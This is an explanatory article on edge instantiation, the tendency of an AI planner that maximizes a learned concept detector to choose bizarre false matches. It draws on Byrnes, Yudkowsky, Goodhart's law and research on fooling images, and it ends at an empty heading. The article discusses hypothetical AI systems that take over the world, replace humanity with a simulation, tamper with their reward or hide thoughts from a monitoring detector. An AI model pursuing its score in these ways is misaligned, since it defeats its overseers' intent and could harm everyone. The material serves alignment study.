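# Edge instantiation when a planner maximizes a learned concept detector

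## A brain-like AI rewarded for plans that match a concept

Edge instantiation is the tendency for the highest-scoring solution to a problem to be a strange extreme that people would not count as what they asked for. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI risk researcher, and it applies to any system that searches many possibilities for the one with the best score. A casual search usually finds something ordinary, but a thorough search may find something that scores very well for reasons nobody had in mind when they designed the score.

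Suppose that an AI plans ahead and favours each plan in proportion to how strongly the plan activates its concept of "human flourishing". The AI learned this concept from examples rather than from a written definition, and the concept is a web of associations that fits some situations better than others. A search for the strongest possible activation could end at a false match, a situation that activates the concept strongly but lacks what people mean by flourishing.

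Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, has spent several years thinking about what he calls brain-like AGI, meaning artificial general intelligence that would learn by algorithms similar to those the human brain uses within a lifetime. Nobody has built one. Byrnes expects it to be a form of model-based reinforcement learning, which means it would learn from rewards and use a model of the world to look ahead and compare courses of action. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), a review of his year's work, he describes its safety problems as somewhat closer to those of the programs that learned Atari games and Go in the 2010s than to those of language models.

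### How a thought gets its valence

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, makes up more than 90% of the brain and starts out knowing nothing. Genes lay down most of the Steering Subsystem in advance. It consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and it supplies the basic drives, such as pain being bad and food being good when an animal is hungry. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, the Learning Subsystem could learn almost anything, and the Steering Subsystem determines what it has to learn.

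The Learning Subsystem builds a world model, a learned, unlabelled model that a person or an AI uses to predict and imagine situations. A decision starts when the planner, which Byrnes calls the Thought Generator, uses this model to propose a thought, such as a plan, a memory or a daydream. The world model limits what the thought can be. For example, someone looking at an empty desk can imagine a cat on it but cannot think that they are seeing one.

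Thought assessors then score the thought. A thought assessor is Byrnes's name for a learned function that takes the brain's current thought as input and predicts one reaction to it, such as tears, salivation or goosebumps. A human brain may have hundreds or thousands of them. Their input is the internal activity of the world model, so a thought alone can trigger them. Imagining kittens shivering in the cold rain can make a person cry because one assessor has learned that this pattern of activity tends to come before crying.

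The Steering Subsystem combines these scores with signals from the body into a single number, the valence, which determines how appealing the thought is. A thought with high valence stays, guides behaviour and leads to further thoughts, while one with very low valence disappears and the planner proposes another. Byrnes gives the example of an imaginary fish that is swimming home to its cave when it reaches a fork in a kelp forest and thinks of turning off to the reef. If that idea scores worse than the cave, the old plan comes back and the fish swims on with barely a twitch. He suspects that trying thoughts in turn evolved from something like the way bacteria steer, by changing direction more often when their surroundings get worse.

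Engineers building such an AI could choose its assessors. An assessor for goosebumps would be of little use, and Byrnes suggests assessors for concepts instead. To make one for human flourishing, people might label videos second by second, marking the good examples, while a learning algorithm fits a function that predicts those labels from the AI's internal activity as the AI watches the videos. This function is a concept detector, which takes the AI's internal activity as input and outputs how strongly a situation or plan matches one concept. The engineers would then freeze the detector and reward the AI according to its output. Byrnes calls this a lousy method with a better than zero chance of working.

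### The moon-lover and the 2023 proposal

Byrnes (2023), in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, described a complete scheme of this kind and explained it with a story about the moon. In the story, the person you admire most tells you that the moon is wonderful, and the remark affects you far more deeply than such remarks normally do. You start to gaze at the moon more, you might collect moon trading cards or volunteer as an astronaut, and you would strongly oppose a villain who planned to blow it up. People attach valence to things like the moon even though it makes little sense to call them good, since they are neither actions nor states of affairs. Byrnes thinks this ability is part of how brains learn.

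His simple model of the effect is additive. A thought has several concepts as its parts, and its valence is a weighted average of theirs:

V(p) = a₁(p)·v₁ + a₂(p)·v₂ + … + aₙ(p)·vₙ

Here p is the thought or plan, vᵢ is the valence of concept i, and aᵢ(p) is the weight of that concept in the thought, which depends partly on what the thinker attends to. A moon poster on a wall has some of the moon's appeal, combined with the thinker's feelings about posters and walls. The formula needs a correction for the villain, because a thought about the moon's destruction also contains the moon. Byrnes proposes that the brain treats this thought as a sequence in which the moon is present and then absent, and that the loss reverses the sign of the valence.

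The proposal for AI is to find the neural activity that corresponds to "human flourishing" and set its valence to a very high number, perhaps setting every other valence to zero. If the other valences are zero, the valence of a plan p is V(p) = a_F(p)·v_F, where a_F(p) is how strongly the plan activates the flourishing concept and v_F is that concept's valence. Because v_F is a fixed positive number, ranking plans by valence is the same as ranking them by how strongly they activate the concept, and no other motivation can change the ranking.

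An AI that valued only one concept might be incompetent, because no real planner can work out from scratch how every useful action, such as charging its battery, would eventually help people flourish. Byrnes would therefore let useful habits acquire some valence of their own by association, as he thinks brains do. He admits that the AI might later pursue one of those habits at the expense of flourishing.

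Byrnes picked flourishing partly because it is comparatively easy to point at, since videos show people doing well or badly. For a target such as "I am being helpful", the engineers would have to identify when the AI was being sincerely helpful, and an insincere AI might behave the same way. He still presented the scheme only as the least bad he knew of. He could not say whether it would lead to a future much better than the present, and he had no plan for reaching the best possible one.

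### The best available match

Byrnes's own objection is that the AI's concept of "human flourishing" is a loose bundle of associations learned from the world as it was during training. No future will fit that bundle perfectly, so an extremely powerful AI would bring about whichever achievable future fits it best, and that future might be bizarre or catastrophic.

Byrnes gives two examples. In one, the AI takes over the world and prevents people and their society from ever changing again, because change would make them resemble the learned pattern less. In the other, it wipes out humanity and runs an endless, modified version of The Sims, a computer game in which players direct the lives of simulated people. Byrnes's point is that the game might match the concept of human flourishing less badly than anything the AI could arrange with real people. To use invented numbers, if the detector's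 output runs from 0 to 1, and the best future with real people scores 0.70 while the modified game scores 0.72, a planner that maximizes the score chooses the game, even though both scores are mediocre.

A frozen society still contains people, and many of them might be living well by today's standards, but it lacks the freedom to grow, which most people would include in flourishing. The Sims case is more clearly a false match because it contains no real people. It is also more speculative, since nobody knows whether a well-trained detector would ever rate a game above real lives. Byrnes offers both cases as random illustrations and doesn't assign them probabilities. He thinks the scheme as a whole could lead to human extinction, is cautiously optimistic that the AI would not torture people on a large scale, and allows that the result might even be rather good.

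He also mentions that a frozen detector can fail over time, even without extreme search. As the AI keeps learning, its world model changes, and the detector may end up responding to something unrelated to flourishing. His tentative responses to these problems include a monitor for unfamiliar situations, "conservatism" about plans that trigger it, and ways for the AI to ask people for clarification.

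Since 2023 Byrnes has grown less hopeful about planting a desire directly. In *My AGI safety research* he compared that approach with modelling the AI's reward function, the rule that determines what counts as reward, on the human social drives behind compassion and the wish for approval. He saw severe problems with both. He thought a planted desire fits badly with an AI that keeps learning and meeting new situations, and that it would give the AI a motivation unlike that of any creature that has ever lived. His main concern about social drives was that they may produce decent behaviour only in agents that run at human speed, in a human society, with some balance of power. By July 2026, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he was "much more pessimistic" about planted desires and was working on the social drives.

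That change of direction does not eliminate extreme optimization. Byrnes expects that a drive to make others feel good would, on its own, lead a powerful AI to maximize pleasure ruthlessly, for instance by strapping everyone to a table with a heroin drip. He hopes that a drive for approval would restrain this by giving the AI something like pride in its own honesty and helpfulness. He does not know how strong each drive would have to be.

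### The smiling faces

Byrnes's examples of the Sims and the heroin drip fit a pattern that Yudkowsky named edge instantiation and illustrated with his own cases. Yudkowsky's hypothesis is that, for most goals people might write down or teach to an AI, the option that best satisfies the goal lies at the edge of the range of options, where it looks unnatural to a human. This refines the philosopher Nick Bostrom's older idea of "perverse instantiation", in which an AI satisfies the stated criteria of its goal in a way that violates what its programmers intended. Yudkowsky's "unforeseen maximization" covers the cases in which this happens because the highest score lies somewhere the programmers did not look, and edge instantiation adds that this place tends to be at the edge.

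Part of the reason, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell observed, is that a system maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained features to extreme values. An AI that made people as safe as possible would leave them no freedom, because almost every freedom carries some risk. Maximization systematically favours odd cases. Vague wording alone would not have this effect, because an AI that picked at random among the things a vague instruction covered might well pick something normal.

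Yudkowsky's best-known example grew out of a dispute with Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In a 2001 article, Hibbard proposed building simple machines that learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more intelligent machines as their innate values. In a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks, Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence with such values would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. The pictures would be tiny because, if more smiles are better and matter is limited, making each one as small as possible produces the most smiles.

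Hibbard (2006) objected by email that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than a human, which would "certainly not be fooled" by molecular pictures. He added that he had already moved on from the 2001 design to one in which the AI would keep learning to recognize people and their happiness, and the people it recognized would correct it.

Yudkowsky (2006) answered the next day that intelligence does not help if it serves the wrong criterion. A system seems stupid to its programmers when it departs from what they wanted, but it searches using the criterion they actually gave it. In his account, a young AI cannot make molecular faces, so no one thinks to tell it that they are not smiles. By the time it can make them, its makers' frowns count for little against a vast number of tiny smiles. Yudkowsky saw no important difference in Hibbard's newer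 design.

Neither man changed his position, and Yudkowsky retold the quarrel in *Magical Categories*, including Hibbard's complaint about Yudkowsky's "preference for drama over reason". An essay in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) explains why the timing of the failure is dangerous in practice. At first the AI makes real people smile, and its designers take this as experimental confirmation that their method works. The failure appears only once the AI can do something stranger.

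Hibbard fairly objected that his machines were to attend to voices and body language as well as faces, and a picture of a smile has neither. The example also combines two mistakes: a sign of happiness is mistaken for happiness itself, and the AI then pursues that sign to an extreme. Correcting the first mistake would make molecular smiley faces much less likely, but it would not answer Yudkowsky's point about timing, which applies to any detector that could be trained only on the kinds of situation that existed at the time.

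### Self-deception, tampering and the wrong concept

Byrnes argues that an AI that values human flourishing would not choose to make itself believe that people are already flourishing, or that "human flourishing" is another name for hydrogen, even if that were easier than changing the world. He compares it to a person who loves the moon and hears that a villain means to destroy it. That person does not try to believe that the moon is a paper circle taped to the ceiling. Altering one's own beliefs takes a plan, and the planner scores that plan by its present values, under which losing the real moon is terrible. This argument works against deliberate self-deception but is weaker against the gradual kind that Byrnes describes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, where people half-consciously shut out someone else's suffering because attending to it feels bad. A false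 match can also occur without any mistaken belief. The AI could know that its Sims are software, and the thought of them could still activate the concept more than any alternative.

Reward tampering, often called wireheading, means interfering with the machinery that produces the reward, for example by overwriting the detector so that it always gives its maximum output. After that, the score carries no information about the world. In edge instantiation, the detector still works as it did when the engineers froze it, and the AI gets a high score by making something in the world that the detector responds to.

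When engineers reward a language model for not triggering a detector of bad thoughts, the model may learn to have the same thoughts in a form that the detector misses. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, argues that a brain-like AI avoids the most direct version of this problem because reward would shape its desires, while a separate, prediction-driven process would shape the world model that the detector reads. A week later he added a correction: if the AI happens upon a plan that the detector misses, reward will make it more likely to repeat that plan. Preventing reward from shaping the world model therefore does not stop a search from finding plans that the detector misjudges.

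The engineers might also wire in the wrong concept. If they locate "human flourishing" by noting which neurons fire when someone in a video says those words, they may have found the concept of a person saying "human flourishing". Byrnes would guard against this by studying when the candidate neurons are active and what they connect to, and he thinks it especially important that the AI regard the real world as real and videos as not real. This error can spoil even modest plans, since an AI that values the spoken phrase has reason from the start to get people to say it, whereas edge instantiation can spoil only the plans found by a very thorough search.

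Suppose that the engineers have avoided that error, and that the AI neither deceives itself nor tampers with its reward. Byrnes has become a little more guarded about whether anyone could get this far. In 2024 he was "pretty optimistic" that it was technically possible, and by January 2026 he called it "pretty plausible". The supposition means that the detector responds to the intended concept and agrees with human judgement across the familiar range of cases. It doesn't mean that the detector agrees with people about every conceivable situation, because then false matches could not exist. The detector can still be wrong about situations unlike any that its teachers showed it, and a powerful planner can reach many of those.

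## Why the highest-scoring plan can lack the concept's meaning

A planner that maximizes a detector's output chooses a false match only if that match scores higher than every genuine instance of the concept and the planner's search is wide enough to find it. Unforeseen maximization can happen because the AI searches more options than its designers considered.

Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Unforeseen maximum* takes its example from a 2009 talk by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. He proposed that an AI should maximize how much better it gets at compressing its sensory data, and he expected this goal to produce science and art. Yudkowsky suggested from the audience that the AI would score higher on this goal by building a device that encrypts long runs of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. Data that had looked random would then compress to almost nothing, and the AI could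 repeat this forever.

Schmidhuber's goal was short enough for a listener to find the flaw during questions. A learned detector has no hand-written formula to check this way, and it may give its highest outputs in situations its training never covered.

### Beyond the training examples

The simplest possible detector is linear. Let z be a list of numbers describing the activity of the AI's world model as it considers a plan, and let w be a list of weights that training has fitted to people's labels. The detector's output is

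f(z) = w·z = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Suppose that the total strength of the activity has a limit R, so that z can be any point in a ball of radius R. Writing ‖z‖ for the length of z and θ for the angle between z and w, the output equals ‖w‖·‖z‖·cos θ. It is largest when z is as long as possible and points in exactly the same direction as w:

z* = R·w/‖w‖, with f(z*) = R·‖w‖

For example, let w = (3, 4), which has length 5. A training example at (2, 1) scores 10. If every training example has a length of at most 10, none can score above 50. A planner that can reach a length of 100 will choose (60, 80), which scores 500 and is at least ten times as far from the origin as any labelled example. The labels are evidence about situations near the examples, but the score of 500 comes from extending a straight line well past them.

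The direction of the maximum is also odd. A real scene of people living well would activate the world model in thousands of ways, most of which don't affect the detector's output. At z* all of that other activity is zero, because it would reduce the strength available along w. The pattern at z* therefore contains everything that raises the detector's score for flourishing and nothing else that a real scene would have.

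Training can also leave some weights undetermined. Suppose z has a third number that was always zero in training, perhaps because it registers whether the people in a scene are simulated and every video showed real ones. The weights (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 12) then give identical outputs on every training example, and on any test made from similar videos. With the second set, the maximum over the same ball moves to about (23, 31, 92), so the highest-scoring pattern consists mostly of the feature that never occurred in training. Many training methods favour small weights and would shrink the 12 towards zero, but the planner would still overshoot along the first two numbers.

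Real detectors are usually neural networks, which can be nonlinear, but a common type behaves linearly far enough from the data. A ReLU network is built from units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. These units divide the input space into regions, and within each region the network is a linear function plus a constant. If someone scales up an input by larger and larger factors, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, as *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) explains, a single linear function plus a constant describes the whole network. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that classifiers of this type almost always give highly confident answers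 there.

Engineers can correct this fault. Hein and his co-authors trained image classifiers to have low confidence far from the data without losing accuracy on ordinary images. The 2023 paper adds an extra class to the network's outputs, and this class dominates the original ones far from the data. Neither repair guarantees sensible outputs at moderate distances, where images that fool classifiers are common.

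A planner also cannot directly set each number in its world model's activity. It can only produce activity by simulating a plan, and some points in the ball may not correspond to any plan.

### Variables that the score leaves out

Simulated people are one example of something people care about that the score may not cover. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) made his point about unconstrained features in general terms, for any function of n variables where the objective depends on only k of them. He compared the problem to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

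A planner can change a variable that has no effect on its score because the variables compete for resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains this with a formal model. In the model, the world has L attributes that a person values, and the person is always better off with more of each. A constraint limits how much of everything can exist at once, and each attribute has a minimum. The person gives a robot a goal that includes only J of the L attributes.

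They proved that if the robot's optimization settles at some final state, every attribute that the goal leaves out has fallen to its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the goal includes. This would increase the robot's score, so the state could not have been final.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes cannot add up to more than 100. The designers tell the system only about revenue and quality, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

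In an invented example, revenue and quality start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system raises revenue and quality, the other two fall, and the total rises to 20 when all four are at 5. The system has no reason to stop there, so it continues until revenue and quality reach about 7.1 each and the other two reach zero, for a total of 14.1, less than at the start. Anyone who watched only the first half of this process would have concluded that the goal was a good one.

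Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that the loss has no limit, roughly, when no single attribute can rise or fall forever without eventually lowering the total. If an omitted attribute can then fall far enough, maximizing any incomplete goal makes the person worse off than any given level.

A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a forum post about a related problem, found the first result unsurprising and perhaps misleading, because the model assumes that getting more of one good thing always means getting less of another. In reality, a change can improve several things at once. The objection is fair for a modest search, which may find many such changes, but weaker for an extreme one, because once a planner has made every improvement that sacrifices nothing, any further improvement requires a trade-off.

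Giving a planner an ordinary target may not stop it from going to extremes. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that if an AI told to make exactly 15 widgets loses points for the squared distance from 15, its expected loss is the variance of the output plus the squared distance of the average from 15. Once the average is right, the AI can still reduce its expected loss by making the variance unusually low, which might mean having spare factories or controlling its suppliers.

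A concept learned from thousands of videos covers far more variables than a goal with two terms, so it leaves fewer out. It is most likely to omit things that never varied in the videos, such as breathable air or the fact that the people were real, because the labels contained no information about how good a scene would be without them.

### Choosing the top score selects for error

Even a detector that is right on average will mislead a planner that always takes the highest score. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this effect in business decisions, where analysts choose the option with the highest estimated value. Their example, which *Optimizer's curse* quotes, has three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate has a random error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the person who picks that option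 should expect it to fall short of its estimate by 0.85, even though no single estimate was biased.

The disappointment grows with the number of options, to about 2.0 for thirty and 4.9 for a million. It shrinks when the options differ in true value, since an option can then score highest because it is better. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty simulation results in the original paper, but this pattern remained.

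Selection also favours options whose estimates are unreliable. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten options. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth minus $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will choose a bad one about nine times in ten, because only the bad options' estimates can be far too high. A detector is likely to be least reliable on plans that are out of distribution, meaning unlike its training examples, so a maximizer will tend to choose one of those.

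A frozen detector gives the same output every time it is run on the same plan, so its errors are not noise that repeated checks would average out. The only randomness is in which plans the planner considers.

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy that treats each estimate as evidence and adjusts it towards the chooser's prior expectation, with a stronger adjustment for less reliable estimates. This would work well in the ten-option example if the chooser knew which estimates had the large errors. The objection on Arbital is that the remedy assumes the prior expectations and reliability figures are correct. If either contains a large mistake, a wide search will tend to find options that are overrated because of it.

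### Four types of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. People now usually state his law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's words: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

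The optimizer's curse belongs to the regressional type. In this type, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. Someone who picks basketball players by height alone will get good players on average but miss some of the best. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this type unavoidable for any inexact measure.

In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the measure and the goal are no longer related in the same way. A simple formula may have fitted the original region well enough but fail outside it, as the linear detector does at (60, 80). The world may also work differently in the new region. For example, a wind gauge might read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation.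 It treats regressional Goodhart as easier to overcome, by Bayesian adjustment, and extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure without advancing the goal. For example, a teacher can raise grades by altering them, without teaching anyone anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a learned scorer may come to reward length, and selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, a planner could produce smiles without happiness, even though the two mostly had the same causes in the training videos.

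The adversarial type needs a second agent with its own goals. In a story about colonial India, for example, the British paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Whether a planner counts as an adversary of its own detector is disputed. The planner in the ten-option example can pick a bad option without wanting to deceive anyone, just by choosing the option with the highest score.

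### A worked example

A small model with invented numbers shows how these effects change as a search gets larger. Each plan has a true value V, how much of the concept's intended meaning it delivers, and an error E, how far the detector overrates it. The planner sees only the score V + E. For an ordinary plan, V and E are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

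One plan in 10,000 is a false match. Its true value is 0, the average for ordinary plans, and its score comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 30. The large spread represents a detector whose output is nearly arbitrary in situations unlike those it was trained on. About half of the false matches score below zero, so the planner never picks them and they do no harm.

Suppose the planner considers 100 plans and picks the one with the highest score. The best score among ordinary plans averages about 3.55. V and E have the same distribution, so each contributes half of that on average, and the winner's true value is about 1.77. The 100 plans have a 1% chance of including a false match. A false match has a little under an even chance of beating 3.55, so a false match wins about once in 200 searches.

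Among a million plans, about 100 are false matches. The highest score among them averages about 75, while the best ordinary plan scores about 6.9. The planner therefore almost always picks a false match, which has a true value of 0. Without false matches, the chosen plan's true value would average about 3.4.

| Plans considered | False matches expected | Chance that a false match wins | Winner's average V | Winner's average V if there were no false matches |
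|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.5% | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 4% | 2.19 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 35% | 1.78 | 2.72 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 98% | 0.05 | 3.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | almost 100% | 0.00 | 3.44 |

The winner's average true value peaks at about 2.2, when the planner considers roughly 2,000 plans. Beyond that, more search lowers the average true value while the winning score keeps rising. Testing would give engineers little warning of this. If they ran 50 trials of 100 plans each, they would most likely see no false match win and would find that the detector picked good plans.

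The Bayesian remedy would work here if the planner had all these distributions. The planner would calculate that a score above about 7 more likely comes from a false match than from an ordinary plan, so it would rank a plan that scored 6 above one that scored 75. But the calculation depends on how common false matches are and how high they score, and a real planner would not have that information.

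### Light and heavy tails

In the worked example, ordinary errors do little harm, even though they account for half of every winning score. The harm comes from rare, very large errors. How rare these are depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly the probability falls as values get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if that probability eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The normal distribution is light-tailed. According to *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, if a normally distributed quantity is at least 4 standard deviations above its mean, the chance that it is at least 5 above is less than 1%.

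If V and E both have normal tails, extreme values of either are so rare that a very high score most likely comes from moderately high values of both. If both have heavy tails, a very high score most likely comes from a huge value of one and an ordinary value of the other. If the error, E, has the heavier tail, the huge value will nearly always be the error.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) turned this reasoning into theorems. The paper assumes that true value and error are independent, and models optimization as a random choice among options whose score exceeds a threshold. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than the true value's, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected true value back to what it was without selection. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true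 value grows without bound as the threshold rises. The paper also proves related results for training that penalizes departures from a starting model.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found the same division. With normal errors, the correlation between measure and goal among the top candidates falls very slowly as selection narrows. When the goal has an upper limit and the errors follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail, selection helps at first, but further selection reverses the gains. A high overall correlation gives little protection. By their rough rule for thicker tails, selecting more narrowly than the top 14% may do harm even when the measure correlates with the goal at 0.99.

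El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose users become attached to whatever they have already seen. The measure used to choose the system's settings underestimated this attachment, but it still had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal across 100,000 settings. The best setting by the true goal scored 56,539 on that goal. The setting that scored highest on the measure got 61,099 on it but only 986 on the true goal. They present this result as suggestive because the simulation is very simple.

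By the formal definition, the error in the worked example is light-tailed, because even the false matches have normally distributed scores. The theorem about light tails does not apply, though, because it assumes that error is independent of true value, and in the example the huge errors occur only in worthless plans. Restoring independence would barely help. If each false match had a true value drawn from the same distribution as an ordinary plan's, plus an error with a standard deviation of 30, a winner that scored 75 would have an expected true value of about 0.08. The planner would have to consider more than 10⁶⁰⁰ plans to bring that back to 1.77. In practice, the result depends on how thick the tail is over the range that a search can reach.

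The assumption that errors are independent of true value is the weakest part of these models as a description of a concept detector. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* noted that smiles on human-looking faces are ordinarily a sign of happiness, but would stop being one in a world where lifeless copies of people far outnumbered people. That error is unlikely to behave like random noise added equally to every situation. Another example from the discussion has normally distributed errors for plans of middling value and no errors for very good or very bad ones. Although this removes some errors, the expected true value then levels off as the score rises instead of growing without limit, because the easiest way to get a very high score is now a middling plan with a large error.

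When the error depends on the true value, selection can also give worse results than no selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of true value, but its tail is thickest for the worst outcomes. Stronger selection then makes the expected true value fall without limit. The worked example is milder, because its false matches are worth as much as an average plan. A future in which an AI has replaced humanity with a computer game would be worth far less.

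Kwa and colleagues provide a little evidence about the tails of real learned scorers. They examined two reward models, which are networks trained to score a language model's answers as people would. The scores that one of them gave to 16,000 texts written by a language model looked approximately normal. A directed search for high-scoring text raised the score from an average of about 0.33 to 2.24, a small gain given that the language model would almost never have written such text. These results are mildly reassuring about those two models. But if false matches were as rare as one in 10,000, a sample of 16,000 would contain only one or two. The method could also only infer errors from the scores it measured.

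### When maximizing the score is harmless

If the detector's errors are modest and about the same size everywhere, a planner should choose the highest-scoring plan it can find. In the last column of the table, searching ten thousand times as many plans raises the true value of the highest-scoring plan from 1.77 to 3.44. The score is twice the true value throughout, but ranking plans by score is still the best available way to choose one. Arbital credits Garrabrant with the general result that if two quantities are jointly normal and positively correlated, choosing the highest value of one is the best way to get a high value of the other.

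Maximization is also harmless when the detector's maximum is a true instance of the concept. For example, a chess program that checks for checkmate by applying the rules would accept only real checkmates, however strange the position or long the search. A learned detector could underrate many good plans and overrate many poor ones and still have this property, as long as no false match scored higher than the best genuine instance. If the scores of the false matches in the worked example had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 30, the highest-scoring of the hundred false matches among a million plans would score about 2.5, and the planner would choose the best ordinary plan, which scores 6.9.

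*The reverse Goodhart problem* notes that maximizing a measure gives, by definition, no more of the goal than maximizing the goal itself would. This doesn't imply that strongly maximizing the measure will eventually reduce how well the goal is met, and for some pairs of measure and goal it won't.

Flourishing is probably not one of the easy cases. Arbital notes that truly happy people would smile more than people do now, but that molecular smiley faces could outnumber those smiles by something like 10³⁰ to one. If a planner is scored on the number of smiles, real happiness is then a local peak, higher than the options around it but far below the highest peak. A planner that began with ordinary plans and made only small improvements might stop there, while one that compared every option would choose a higher-scoring one.

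## What most strongly activates units in artificial networks

Image-recognition networks are a good place to look for real examples of false matches, because researchers can search for the image that a network scores highest and inspect it. Feature visualization means constructing an input that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. The unit may be a single neuron, a channel of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image, or the output for a category such as "baseball". Like a concept detector, each of these is a learned function that turns an input into a number.

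### From noise to a picture

Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. Feature visualization keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image instead. Let x be the image's pixel values and a(x) the unit's activation. The procedure is:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Calculate the gradient ∇a(x), which gives, for each pixel, how fast the activation would rise if that pixel became brighter.
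3. Change every pixel slightly in the direction of the gradient, so that the new image is x + η∇a(x), where η is a small step size.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the activation stops rising.

For a linear detector, the gradient equals the detector's weights everywhere, so the search moves in a straight line. In a deep network, the gradient changes with the image, and the search may stop at a local peak.

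In this plain form, the search usually produces an image resembling coloured static with fine repeating patterns, which activates the unit strongly but contains nothing people can recognize. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) traces part of the problem to network layers that skip across the image in strides and so pass the gradient back unevenly.

To get recognizable pictures, researchers add regularizers, which steer the search away from such static. The search may maximize a(x) − λR(x), where R(x) measures a fault such as sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets how much the fault counts. Another regularizer shifts, rotates or rescales the image a little before each step, so that only patterns robust to these changes still activate the unit. With these additions, the search produces edges and textures for units in early layers, and parts of animals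 or buildings for units in later layers.

The recognizable pictures therefore depend on the regularizers, which act as a rough prior over natural images. The maximum of a(x) is at least as high as the activation of any regularized picture, so maximizing activation alone gives no basis for preferring the regularized picture.

### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled*, showed that an image can score highly for a category without looking like a member of it. They mainly used artificial evolution, in which a program made random changes to a population of images and kept those that a trained classifier labelled with more confidence. For handwritten digits, the program found images that no person would take for digits but that the classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence. For a network trained on photographs in 1,000 categories, images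 evolved from regular patterns reached a median confidence of about 88%.

Many of these patterns were related to their category. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" was a grid of buttons. The evolutionary search had kept the features that distinguish a category and dropped the rest. The score rewarded this because a classifier's confidence measures how much better an image fits one category than all the others, and the network had no category for images that show no object. A detector that measured only how strongly an image matches one category would not have that particular fault.

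An adversarial example, an input constructed to make a learned model misjudge it, can also look ordinary. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes making one by calculating how each pixel affects the classifier's error and then changing all the pixels very slightly in the direction that increases it. The photograph looks the same to people, but the classifier confidently identifies a different object.

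Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these errors come from real regularities in the data rather than random flaws in the network. They altered images so that a classifier took them for another category, gave them that wrong label, and trained a new network only on these images. To a person, the training set would look mislabelled. Yet the new network correctly classified ordinary test images far more often than chance, reaching about 63% accuracy in one version with ten categories. The faint patterns must therefore also have carried information about the categories in natural photographs.

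The essay compares this result with an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues, who trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in a high-dimensional space. After a million examples, the network made no errors on 10 million test points. But most axes of its decision boundary were wrong, so it misclassified some other points on the spheres, and no useful pattern explains those errors.

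On either explanation, more examples and tests of the same kind would not be enough to rule out false matches.

### What synthetic maxima tell people about a unit

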